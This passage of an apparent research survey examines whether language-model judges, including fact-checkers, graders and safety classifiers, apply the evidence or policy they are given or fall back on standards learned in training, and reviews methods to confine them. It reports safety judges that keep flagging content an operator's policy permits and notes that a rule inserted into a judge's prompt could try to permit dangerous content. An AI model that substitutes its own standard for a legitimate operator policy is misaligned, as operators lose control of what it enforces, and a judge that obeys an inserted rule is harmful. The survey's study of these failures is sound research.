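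The researchers tested the method on six models, with genuine evidence half the time and false evidence the other half. Overall accuracy was 57 to 63 percent, and on four models the method beat every alternative they tried. A verifier that always followed the evidence could score no more than 50 percent on this mix, but few real collections of evidence are half false. Qwen3-32B did best, scoring 69.1 percent with genuine evidence and 56.8 percent with false evidence. If more than about 65 percent of the evidence were genuine, a verifier that read it well and always followed it would be more accurate than Qwen3-32B using the method.

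Stability is also an imperfect sign of truth. A model can be consistently wrong, and if genuine evidence makes its answers unstable, this method returns it to its original wrong answer. Well-written false evidence may produce stable answers.

### Real studies, false claims

People who spread health misinformation often cite real research. For example, some cite a study to support the false claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The study found that a related drug, chloroquine, reduced infection with an earlier coronavirus in cell cultures, which doesn't show that either drug cures COVID-19 in people.

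*Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 84 claims like this. Without evidence, GPT-4 called 3.6 percent of them true (about three claims). With passages from the misrepresented studies, it called 27.4 percent true (about 23 claims). Llama 3 8B went from 8.3 to 44.4 percent.

This shows that evidence can make a verdict worse, but it is a weaker argument for verifiers that trust their memory than it looks. A verifier confined to the passages should also have rejected these claims or abstained, because the passages don't support them. The models misread the passages, and their memory would have led them to the right verdict anyway. Memory also had an advantage that it won't have with new misinformation, because fact-checkers had already published articles about these claims and the models may have seen them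 in training.

### Bias before the verifier reads anything

A model's knowledge can also influence which evidence the verifier gets. HerO, an open fact-checking system, has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim and then searches for real text that resembles it. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) deliberately biased this step. They told Llama 3.1 8B to write supporting, refuting, and balanced articles about each of 500 claims.

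About half of the retrieved documents changed with the instruction, but the share of claims given each label shifted by at most 4 percentage points. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the verifier may have selected the same key evidence each time, or that the different documents contained similar information. A verifier that relied mostly on memory would also give stable verdicts.

Their other experiment is evidence against that last explanation. With no documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Not Enough Evidence" on 235 of the 500 claims and gave a verdict on the other 265. In the full system, it answered "Not Enough Evidence" on only 12. So for at least 223 claims, it gave a verdict in the full system but not from memory. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the totals, so it would help to compare the verdicts claim by claim.

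The model refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims when told to write in support of them, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, but for only two when told to refute them. These refusals could tilt the search towards refuting evidence, and a verifier that used only the evidence it received could not correct for this.

### A fault in one test and a merit in the other

A verifier that answers from memory instead of the text can fail Deng and colleagues' test but pass Sun and colleagues'. Suppose it is checking the claim that Queen started in London, which it has memorized. Deng and colleagues delete the sentence that supports the claim, and the verifier fails if it still answers "supported". Sun and colleagues change the sentence to say Manchester and count the same answer as a pass, even though the text now contradicts the claim.

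A verifier that follows instructions well could pass both tests, since one prompt tells it to rule strictly on the evidence and the other invites it to use what it knows. Neither team ran the other's test, so we don't know how many models can pass both. Researchers could find out by giving a verifier each claim with four documents: the original, one without the supporting sentences, one that contradicts the claim, and one on another subject. The verifier would judge each document under both instructions, always with the option to abstain. If its own belief about the claim affected its verdicts under the strict instruction, that would be a real failure to stay within the evidence.

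Whether a verifier should rely only on the evidence it is given depends first on what its verdict is supposed to mean. When the task is to check whether a report supports a summary, the verifier's outside knowledge can only confuse the answer. Someone who wants to know whether a claim is true should care about d, the share of disagreements in which the evidence is right.

The tests so far can't provide that number because researchers chose how much of the evidence would be false. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) compared artificial test sets with DRUID, which contains real retrieved evidence. Llama 3.1 8B's verdict from memory conflicted with 58 percent of the supporting evidence in DRUID and 97 percent in CounterFact, an artificial set. Conflicts are therefore common in practice, though less so than in artificial tests. These figures don't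 show whether the model or the evidence was right.

Anyone who runs a fact-checking system could measure d for their own sources by collecting cases in which the verifier's belief and the evidence disagree, then having people establish the truth. A couple of hundred cases would be enough to distinguish a d of 55 percent from one of 70 percent. They should measure each kind of source separately, because d could be very different for an encyclopedia and a company's press releases. They would also need to repeat the measurement whenever they changed the model, since d depends on the verifier's knowledge.

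## Whether safety judges apply the policy they are handed

A safety judge that passes a message about wine under a policy against alcohol is applying a standard it learned in training instead of the policy. A fact-checker that overrides its evidence, by contrast, often does so because the evidence conflicts with information it learned in training.

According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), Meta trained each version of Llama Guard, its family of safety classifiers, on one fixed list of harms and tested it on the same list. General-purpose models from different companies probably learn similar standards. Alloula and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others worked on a shared list of 13 hazard categories.

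### Thirteen judges and two questions

Alloula and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three models built for safety classification. The prompts were in English, French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. The basic policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. It allowed neutral information on every topic except child sexual abuse.

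The researchers asked whether extra information about a prompt changes a judge's verdict, which they call sensitivity, and whether a new policy does, which they call steerability. They measured both by the share of verdicts that flip:

steerability = prompts whose verdict changes under the new policy / all prompts

They also measured accuracy under each policy. Human annotators had recorded each prompt's topic and severity separately, so the researchers could work out the right verdict under a new policy without collecting new labels.

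### Explaining new words

To test sensitivity, the researchers used 194 English prompts that mention slang or events from after July 2024, close to when many of the judges' training data ended. Adding a short explanation to each prompt raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10 percent. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the judge flags.

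Explanations gave no consistent benefit on 779 prompts in the other four languages. About half of these prompts depended on local knowledge. The judges kept their verdicts on more than 70 percent of the 779 prompts, and changed about twice as many verdicts on the prompts about recent concepts. In both sets, they changed their verdicts more often on prompts with rare words. Models answering questions are similarly easier to sway on unfamiliar subjects.

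A judge could reasonably keep its verdict here, because the explanations never changed the right answer. In one prompt, a user sees people posting "learn Chinese" and asks whether everyone will soon be speaking it. The explanation says the phrase is a taunt aimed at athletes who play badly. No judge changed its verdict, and there was little reason to, since the question looks harmless either way. Irrelevant explanations barely reduced accuracy. This half of the study suggests that judges use information they didn't already have, and it is only weak evidence that they resist changing their verdicts.

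### Changing the policy

The results on steerability are worse. The researchers first removed the safety definition, and average accuracy changed by at most about 0.02. The definition may simply have matched what the judges learned in training.

They then tried two altered policies. One made all self-harm content safe and all sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of the five topics unsafe, so that even "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" broke the rules. On the multilingual prompts, the judges changed an average of about 5 percent of their 779 verdicts, when they should have changed more than 15 percent. Accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

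Some of this shortfall may come from judges misreading the prompts. The 15 percent target seems to depend on judges understanding each prompt as the annotators did, but even under the original policy, their balanced accuracy on these prompts was only 67 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A judge that already flagged neutral questions about self-harm would have fewer verdicts left to change when the policy became stricter.

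### Ball sports, and classes called "1" and "2"

Two further experiments help identify the cause. In one, the policy classed only mentions of ball sports as unsafe. Most judges scored above 95 percent on 240 texts about ball sports, other sports and unrelated subjects, so they could apply an arbitrary rule. Two of the specialist judges, Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard, did much worse.

The researchers then applied the ball-sports rule to dangerous prompts that had nothing to do with sport. The right verdict under the rule was always "safe," and most judges gave it. But the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, got 15 to 45 percent wrong. These judges had mostly applied the rule correctly to harmless texts, so the dangerous content probably led them to use the safety standard they learned in training instead.

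The other experiment removed all mention of safety. The researchers asked the judges to sort prompts into classes "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe," using the same criteria as before. Under the altered policies, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as they had with the original labels, though still fewer than they should have.

More flips didn't always come with higher balanced accuracy. In the second half of the table, the judges assessed a chatbot's response along with the user's request.

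| Material | Policy | "Safe" or "unsafe" | "1" or "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual requests | Original | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| Multilingual requests | Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | 57.5 | 68.1 |
| Multilingual requests | Any mention unsafe | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Multilingual responses | Original | 72.6 | 70.8 |
| Multilingual responses | Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Multilingual responses | Any mention unsafe | 68.4 | 49.4 |

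Renaming the classes fully restored accuracy in one case but reduced it to chance in another. Across all the datasets, renaming helped in eight of ten comparisons under altered policies.

The new prompt also had a clearer layout, which may explain some of the improvement. It spelled out, topic by topic, what belonged in each class, while the original listed the topics and left the judge to combine them with a general rule about severity. A fairer comparison would use the clearer layout in both prompts and change only the names of the classes. Still, the judges did about equally well with either prompt under the original policy, so the new layout didn't make the task easier in general. The word "unsafe" probably carries a meaning from training that a new definition only partly replaces.

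### Judges that follow a change in strictness

Other researchers have found judges that respond strongly to a new policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had five models judge records of AI agents' actions under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. For example, the strict policy prohibited any violation, while the lenient one prohibited only clear and significant violations. The judges changed 32 to 71 percent of their verdicts. Of the 516 changes, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should have.

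The choice of cases may explain much of the difference from Alloula and colleagues' results. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many cases that human annotators had labelled differently under strict and lenient standards. A judge can rate a borderline case more leniently while still applying its own standard of harm, whereas Alloula and colleagues' altered policies often required it to reverse a clear verdict. The direction of the changes is also an easy test to pass, because a judge that called everything safe under the lenient policy would get a perfect score.

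The same judges also changed their verdicts when the policy's meaning stayed the same. Moving a policy's exceptions to the front, without altering them, changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond the normal variation between identical runs. Weng and colleagues' figures show that judges react much more strongly to meaningful changes than to meaningless ones, although they conclude that the two reactions are about equally strong. The most capable judge they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed 59 percent of its verdicts when the policy became lenient, all in the right direction. When they only reworded the policy, its verdicts changed no more than when they ran the same prompt again.

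*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, in which models judge the same image under different policies. It pairs 265 images with an average of 7.55 policies each. One policy might allow nudity in medical or educational images, while another, for a family service, blocks all nudity. The paper reports ordinary accuracy and a paired score, which gives a model credit only if it correctly handles a change of policy on the same image.

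| Judge | Accuracy | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 50.6 |

People who checked a sample answered correctly about 89 percent of the time, so the rules were usable. A model can also lose points by misreading the image or losing track of the seven rules in each set, but Llama Guard's score of almost zero suggests that it hardly responded to the policy.

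In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) used a removal test like the one for fact-checkers. They took content that broke a policy and deleted only the broken rules from the policy, so the right verdict became "safe." The small general-purpose model Qwen3-4B gave that verdict 64 percent of the time, or 82 percent with reasoning turned on. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers built to apply custom policies, gave it 36 percent of the time. Qwen3-4B was much worse than DynaGuard-8B at finding violations under the full policy, so part of its lead may come from a tendency to answer "safe."

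When Li and colleagues removed the whole policy, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points. Alloula and colleagues had found almost no change, probably because their policy was close to what models learn anyway, which made it easier to guess than custom rules.

Reasoning seems to help models follow a policy, at least small open ones. It also raised Qwen3.5-35B's paired score on the image test from 18.6 to 29.8.

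### Grading instructions outside safety

Models that judge writing and reasoning also have standards learned in training. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores with human ratings on eight datasets. The models received one of three levels of instruction: a general request to rate quality, the name of a criterion such as "logicality," or a full rubric that defined the criterion and described what earned each score. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the human ratings was 0.414 with the general request, 0.468 with the criterion's name and 0.469 with the full rubric.

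The full rubric added almost nothing for GPT-4 once it had the criterion's name. But the human raters presumably used words like "fluency" much as the model does, and Murugadoss and colleagues left testing contradictory instructions for later work. Rubrics did help with less conventional criteria. On one set of creative stories, the average correlation with human ratings across models rose from 0.273 with the name alone to 0.340 with the full rubric.

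Political scientists have a similar problem when they use models to label texts. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) warns that if a researcher defines "protest" narrowly, the model may use its general idea of a protest instead. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, 2026) tested this with political events, where a model had to identify what one actor did to another. Four open models averaged an F1 of 0.457 when given only the category names and 0.633 when given clear definitions and examples, so they evidently used the instructions. But reversing the order of the entries changed 21.2 percent of the labels on a sample of 312 examples, although every definition stayed the same. Performance was also low when the study attached the category names to different definitions. This fits the result with classes "1" and "2," because a model can follow the usual meaning of a familiar name instead of an unfamiliar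 definition, and a bare number has much less meaning of its own.

Numbers aren't completely neutral, though. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed rating scales so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst grade. A judge that follows the rubric should give the opposite number and so express the same opinion. Since judges vary even when nothing changes, the researchers subtracted the agreement after reversal from the agreement between two ordinary runs:

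gap = agreement between identical runs − agreement after reversal

On news summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated its own scores 97.7 percent of the time but agreed with them only 80.8 percent of the time after the reversal, a gap of about 17 points. GPT-5.4 had a gap of about 4 points. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the gap was above zero in 34 of 35 combinations, though some gaps were tiny.

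For six of the seven judges, the gap on news summaries was smallest when they rated a summary's consistency with its article and largest when they rated its coherence or relevance. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier when they can check a criterion against a text. If so, giving a judge evidence may also make it follow its instructions more reliably.

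A judge that disagrees with human graders may still be following its rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that judges may read the rubric literally while human raters rely on unwritten conventions. For instance, an essay rubric may be written for graders who know how other learners write. The study's data can't separate this explanation from the effect of shared training.

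Written rules also have gaps, and language-model judges tend to fill them the same way. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, describes a study of the Thai bar exam in which three examiners disagreed because the grading regulation did not cover a point. Of the 26 models tested as judges, 22 gave scores that fit or nearly fit the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible.

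### Should a safety judge resist a new policy?

Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have made safety judges resistant to changed instructions on purpose. This resistance can help when someone inserts a rule permitting dangerous content into a judge's prompt, or when an operator leaves out an important category by mistake. One of the altered policies in their study declared all self-harm content safe, which would include messages that encourage it. If a company adopted that policy by accident, a judge that kept flagging such messages might save lives.

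But protection against weaker rules doesn't explain why judges also failed to follow the policy that made any mention of the five topics unsafe. An attacker would gain little from a stricter policy, and an operator who writes one for a children's service presumably wants it applied. The protection also seems weak if asking judges to answer "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe" removes much of it.

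A safety judge that fails to apply the policy it is given harms organisations with legitimate policies of their own. A newspaper may need to allow descriptions of violence that a general chatbot would avoid, and a service in a country that restricts alcohol may need to block questions about wine. Alloula and colleagues warn that such organisations may think they are applying their own policy when they are applying a leading AI laboratory's.

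A judge's failure to apply the policy it is given can be hard to notice. Suppose an organisation's policy differs from the judge's trained standard on 15 percent of messages, and the judge changes its verdict on a third of those. If it makes no other mistakes, it will be right on 90 percent of messages, which looks respectable. But it will still apply its trained standard to two-thirds of the messages where the two differ.

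Developers offer judges with adjustable rules. *SingGuard* (2026), for example, describes a judge with a default policy that operators can narrow, expand or replace. Developers could still make a few rules unchangeable, such as a ban on sexual content involving children, if they published those rules and enforced them with a separate check. For everything else, the judge could apply the operator's policy and attach a warning when the policy appears to permit something dangerous, much as a grader can follow an answer key and report that the key looks wrong.

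Alloula and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and steerability, so choosing the most accurate judge won't ensure that it applies the policy it is given. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable judges they tested and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. An organisation has to test steerability separately, using messages on which its own policy and the judge's usual standard lead to different verdicts.

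## Methods that hold a judge to the evidence

Instructions alone don't reliably confine a judge. A firm warning hardly helped GPT-4o follow answer keys that were plausible but false. Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" improved safety judges' accuracy under one altered policy but reduced it to chance under another. Other methods, roughly from least to most expensive, change what the judge sees, how a program calculates the judge's verdict, or how developers train the judge. Researchers have tested several of these methods only on models that write answers, not on judges.

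### Hiding names

A program can hide the subject of a question from a grader by replacing the names in the prompt with labels. A grader that reads "PLACE1 is made up of a series of ..." instead of a sentence about Iceland can't use the fact that Iceland has volcanoes, so it has little reason to reject the answer key "glaciers."

*On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification* (2019) describes a way to hide names from automated fact-checkers. A label such as "person-c1" replaces each name in the claim, and the same label replaces that name wherever it appears in the evidence. Names that appear only in the evidence get a different kind of label. The labels still show whether the claim and the evidence mention the same person, but not who that person is.

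The method takes very little computing time, but it also removes knowledge that a judge needs to understand what it reads. A verifier given "There are Algerians in PLACE1" can't conclude that there are Algerians in PLACE2, even if the hidden names are Paris and France. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question-answering model that correctly named the United Kingdom as the European country with the most Nobel laureates in science. When a label replaced "Europe," the model answered with an invented label, "<COUNTRY NAME>." In another example, hiding names turned a wrong answer into a right one, but only by coincidence.

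Hiding names also doesn't affect a judge's beliefs that don't depend on a name. GPT-4o would still have had the background information that motor oil is bad for a toothache, and the word "wine" would still be in a safety judge's input.

### Requiring a quotation

If a judge has to quote its evidence, a program can check the quotations. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of how well models follow professional codes of ethics, requires its judge to quote the offending part of an answer whenever it finds that the answer breaks a prohibition. Only 62 percent of the 1,343 quotations appeared word for word in the answer, but most of the mismatches were harmless. The judge had left out formatting symbols in 288 cases and shortened or reordered the words in 133. Only 85 quotations, about 6 percent, didn't appear in the answer at all.

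A strict program would therefore have rejected more than a third of these verdicts, mostly for trivial reasons. The program should ignore formatting when it looks for a match, and someone should read the verdicts that still fail.

Matching a quotation to its source shows only that the words exist there. *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of reasoning about Canadian law, notes this limit of its own quotation check and adds a judge to assess whether the reasoning is sound. The judge must work through the full statute, and for some questions reach its own result, before it reads the answer's conclusion. This order should make a persuasive conclusion less likely to influence the judge.

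*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers, gives its judge a claim, the question that prompted it, and the passage the claim cites from a clinical guideline. The judge's instructions allow only the passage as support and rule out outside knowledge. The judge may use the question to find out which patient the claim is about, but not as evidence. If the passage doesn't fully support the claim, the judge must decide whether the claim overstates something in the passage or adds a point the passage doesn't mention.

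The second of these covers true claims added from memory, such as that Freddie Mercury sang for Queen. Asking the judge directly about such claims seems more useful than a general warning against using outside knowledge. A quotation can mislead when the next sentence of the document qualifies it, so a judge that sees only the quotation may approve a claim that the full document contradicts.

### Offering a way not to decide

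A judge can't abstain if its only options are "supported" and "refuted." But many judges still take a side when they have other options, as Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found. (This is not the Xu who led the work on ContextualJudgeBench.)

Xu used 150 real-world claims from AVeriTeC that annotators had labelled as having conflicting evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. According to the evidence, they don't in healthy people, but there is a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. Xu took a vote of three older models on each claim. For the mask claim, the vote came out as "refuted," with an average confidence of 96 percent, even though "conflicting" was an available label.

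Xu then tested four newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In the prompt, Xu explained when to choose "conflicting," gave three worked examples and told the judges not to reduce such cases to one side. The judges still picked a side on 21 to 48 percent of the 150 claims, compared with 59 to 64 percent when the prompt only named the four labels. The paper is inconsistent about whether the detailed instructions also led judges to call one-sided evidence conflicting more often.

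Missing evidence caused similar errors. The three older models together gave a verdict on 6 of 35 claims that the evidence didn't settle, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so on 3.

The judges seem to take a side because they are biased towards a definite verdict, much as reward models score an answer above a refusal. Memory probably isn't the main cause. Xu asked the judges in a separate conversation whether the evidence had two sides. The two judges for which this check was reliable identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly taken a side. Xu had turned reasoning off or down, so the judges might do better in ordinary use. Nobody has independently confirmed the "conflicting" labels.

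Another method is to have the judge break the claim into parts and assess the evidence for each before giving a verdict. This reduced the errors of three of the four judges, but corrected only about half of those errors. For the strongest judge, most of the improvement came with the tradeoff that it called one-sided evidence conflicting.

An option to abstain is still worth having, because without it even a judge that relied only on the evidence would have to guess when the evidence was insufficient. The option needs a precise description, and the judge's confidence is a poor guide to when it should have abstained.

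### Running the judge without the evidence

Anyone who runs a judge can audit it by getting each verdict twice, once with the evidence and once without. This doubles the number of calls to the judge, but checking a sample of cases is enough. If the two verdicts rarely differ, the judge either isn't using the evidence or doesn't need it for those cases.

*ProofPatch* (2026) shows that these can be hard to tell apart. Its judge decides whether a mathematical statement written for the proof checker Lean means the same as the original in ordinary language. Lean can sometimes show that a statement is false or contradictory. The judge's accuracy was 84.5 percent without this evidence from Lean and 84.0 percent with it.

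The evidence was still useful when it contradicted the judge. It pointed to a definite fault in only 47 of nearly 1,500 statements, and the judge agreed on 40 of them. When a program let the evidence overrule the judge on the other seven, five verdicts improved. Total accuracy, at 84.7 percent, barely changed because there were so few disagreements.

An audit should therefore check individual verdicts, especially where the judge's unaided verdict conflicts with the evidence. *ProofPatch* also suggests a simple alternative for evidence that a program can read, in which the program enforces the few clear results itself and leaves the rest to the judge.

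### Context-aware decoding

The same two runs can be used to change the verdict. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, called context-aware decoding, for models that write answers. In the paper's example, the model LLaMA was given a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina had won, it still answered "Two," which had been right when its training data was collected.

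Before it produces each word, a language model gives every possible next word a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Context-aware decoding calculates these scores with and without the document and combines them:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with evidence − a × score without evidence

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and at zero nothing changes. The formula is equivalent to taking the score with evidence and adding a times the difference the evidence made. It therefore favors whatever the evidence made more likely, even if that wasn't the model's first choice.

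In this invented example, a = 0.5 and the grader's answer key contradicts its memory. The response matches the key, so the right verdict is "Correct."

| Verdict | Score with key | Score without key | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.0 |
| Incorrect | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 × 1.4 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.6 |

With the key in the prompt, the grader's verdict is still "Incorrect", and "Correct" has a probability of about 40 percent. But the key raised the score for "Correct" by 2.0 and the score for "Incorrect" by only 0.4. The adjustment gives weight to that difference, which raises the probability of "Correct" to about 60 percent and changes the verdict. Any a above 0.25 would change the verdict.

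The method can also cause errors when the evidence agrees with the grader's memory. Suppose the grader scores "Correct" at 2.0 and "Incorrect" at 0.5 from memory. A long, badly written key supports the response but makes the grader less sure, so the scores with the key are 1.0 and 0.8. Without the adjustment, the grader would still give the right verdict. With it, the scores become 0.5 and 0.95, and the grader marks a correct response wrong.

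Shi and colleagues used a = 1 for conflicts between a text and a model's memory. On passages with swapped names, this raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 9.6 to 37.7 percent for the largest LLaMA model they tested. For FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, the share rose only from 73.0 to 77.1 percent.

The method can help newer models less and harm them more. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it and several successors on four open model families. They sorted questions by whether each model could already answer them correctly, and supplied a true or a false text. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3 8B's answers that exactly matched the true answer.

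| Method | True text, wrong memory | False text, right memory | True text, right memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| Context-aware decoding | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| AdaCAD | 51.5 | 3.3 | 48.5 |
| Adaptive Regime Routing | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |

AdaCAD makes a larger adjustment towards the text when the text changes the model's probabilities more. Adaptive Regime Routing, which Jiang and colleagues propose, can also adjust back towards the model's memory when the model is less sure of its top choice with the text than without it.

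Jiang and colleagues treat the low scores in the middle column as a failure, but the text there is false, so a model confined to it should score zero. Their method suits people who want the model to judge its sources, but by this standard it makes the model worse, because it raised the share of answers that stuck to memory from 4.5 to 33.3 percent.

The big losses with true texts count against context-aware decoding, but they may matter less for judges. Much of the trouble was with the length of answers. Llama 3 kept writing after it had given the answer, while Qwen2.5 stopped too early and wrote "Alexander" for Alexander Fleming. Mistral sometimes produced strings of underscores. A judge that has to choose one of two labels can't make these mistakes.

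Another successor, *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), tries to prevent needless changes. If the text hardly alters the probabilities and the model is already confident, the method uses the scores the model gives without the text.

None of these studies tested the method on a judge. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, came closest, but aimed to correct a bias in scoring. Judges that rate summaries often favor a particular number regardless of the summary, and small models of the same family favor the same one. Fujinuma subtracted a small model's scores from a larger one's to cancel this bias. For Qwen2.5 14B, the average correlation with human ratings of coherence rose from 0.392 to 0.438. The result depended on which model was subtracted. On the usual 1-to-5 scale, the correlation was 0.470 with the smaller model but only 0.282 with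 the 7-billion-parameter model.

Testing context-aware decoding on graders would be easy. Most of the graders that Lee and colleagues tested with false answer keys are open models, so researchers could repeat the experiment with *a* set to several values. They would need access to the models' scores, which rules out services that return only text. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that the method takes twice as much computing, because the model has to run both with and without the text.

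### Changing the model's attention

Other researchers alter the model's internal workings. Language models contain many attention heads, small components that pass information between parts of the text. According to Sun and colleagues, who compared models on five tasks, a team led by Zhuoran Jin reported in 2024 that some heads specialise in memory and others in context, meaning the supplied text. Jin's team switched off or altered the heads that caused conflicts between the two. In 2025 a team led by Gaotang Li proposed a two-step method, with each step targeting either the memory heads or the context heads.

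If changing a few attention heads changes which source a model follows, then the two sources must compete partly in identifiable places, not only in the final scores. But heads can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly, so the heads chosen on one set of conflicts might be the wrong ones for the next, and a permanent fix is unlikely.

Deng and colleagues identified the most active neurons in a verifier when it checked claims against documents and when it checked them from memory. The two sets overlapped by 73 percent. Activity doesn't prove that a neuron affects the verdict, but so much overlap suggests that both kinds of checking rely on mostly the same neurons, and that suppressing one kind could impair the other.

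These interventions need access to the model's internals. A grader would be a good first judge to test them on. Researchers could look for attention heads that matter when a grader rejects a false answer key, then check whether altering those heads makes its grading worse when the key is correct.

### Training on missing evidence

Deng and colleagues trained a verifier to change its verdict when the deciding evidence is removed. Their method, REAL, uses each claim twice. The verifier first sees the full document and has to give the right label and cite the evidence. It then sees the same document without the sentences that settle the claim, and has to answer "not enough information" and cite nothing. If the claim is that Queen started in London, the second document no longer mentions London.

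The training minimises

loss = −log P(right label and evidence | full document) − log P(abstain | document without evidence)

Suppose a verifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 with the evidence, but abstains with a probability of only 0.2 without it. Using natural logarithms, the two parts of REAL's loss are about 0.11 and 1.61. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the first part, so it would change the verifier little. REAL uses both, so it would mainly train the verifier to abstain when the evidence is missing.

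The method needs labels that cover every supporting sentence. If annotators mark one and miss another, deleting the marked sentence leaves a document that still supports the claim, and training would penalize the verifier for a correct judgment. Deng and colleagues therefore used three other models to find evidence the annotators had missed, and added the sentences that most of them chose to the labels.

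They trained Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER and tested it on other collections without further training. The table compares FEVER with Climate-FEVER, a set of real claims about the climate. Sensitivity is again the share of accuracy the verifier loses after the first deletion. "With evidence" counts a label only if the verifier also cited at least one correct sentence.

| Training | FEVER, accuracy | FEVER, sensitivity | Climate-FEVER, accuracy | Climate-FEVER, with evidence | Climate-FEVER, sensitivity |
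|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 43.8 | 69.4 | 63.4 | 37.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 10.8 | 84.5 | 61.9 | 3.9 |
| Ordinary, with added evidence labels | 96.1 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 7.7 |
| REAL | 95.7 | 99.1 | 74.9 | 68.7 | 95.6 |

On FEVER, ordinary fine-tuning made the verifier much more accurate but much less dependent on its evidence. After one deletion from the evidence, it still gave the original label to about 86 percent of all claims, compared with less than 1 percent after REAL. The two verifiers had similar accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

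The comparison somewhat favors REAL. Deng and colleagues left out FEVER's "not enough information" claims, so the verifier trained with ordinary fine-tuning had no examples of when to abstain. It may have learned that the answer was always "supported" or "refuted." Adding ordinary examples of abstention to its training data would make the comparison fairer and show how much of the gain comes from pairing each claim with its own damaged document.

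Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, REAL lost little or no accuracy on FEVER and on Deng and colleagues' scientific and COVID-19 claims, but it scored almost ten points lower on Climate-FEVER. Climate-FEVER is therefore an exception to their statement that the stronger dependence on evidence doesn't reduce accuracy. The extra evidence labels can't explain the loss, because training with those labels but without deletions gave 84.8 percent.

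Some of the lost verdicts may have been ones a confined judge shouldn't give. After ordinary fine-tuning, the verifier got 84.5 percent of the labels right, but for more than a quarter of those it cited no correct evidence. In those cases it may have relied on memory or on clues in the wording. With REAL, accuracy fell much less when correct evidence was also required, and by that measure REAL beat ordinary fine-tuning by about seven points.

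Still, the verifier trained with added labels but no deletions gave the right label with correct evidence on 74.9 percent of the claims, six points more than the one trained with REAL. So of the ten points lost to the deletions, about six were verdicts that the evidence supported and the verifier could have justified. Climate-FEVER provides isolated sentences from several sources instead of a coherent document, and training with REAL probably made the verifier abstain too readily on such material.

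Whether this is worth it depends on what happens when the verifier abstains. A newsroom that passes doubtful claims to a researcher can tolerate a verifier that abstains too often, since the researcher will find the evidence. A system that drops every claim its verifier can't settle would lose true claims. Users of either system should test the trained verifier on their own kind of documents, because the good results on FEVER didn't fully carry over.

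REAL also teaches only one part of confinement, because the evidence in training was either present or missing and never contradicted what the model had already learned. A verifier could learn to abstain when the sentence about London is removed and still answer "supported" when that sentence is changed to say Manchester. Training on replaced evidence as well would be a natural extension, and would suit graders better because they rarely receive an empty answer key.

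### Rewarding each step

A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and training that rewards only verdicts will reinforce the bad reason too. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) studied this problem in models that write answers. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the one on Canadian law.) They split the models' reasoning into steps and counted a step as faithful only if the supplied text states or logically implies it. In their test set, about half of the chains of reasoning with an unfaithful step still reached the right answer.

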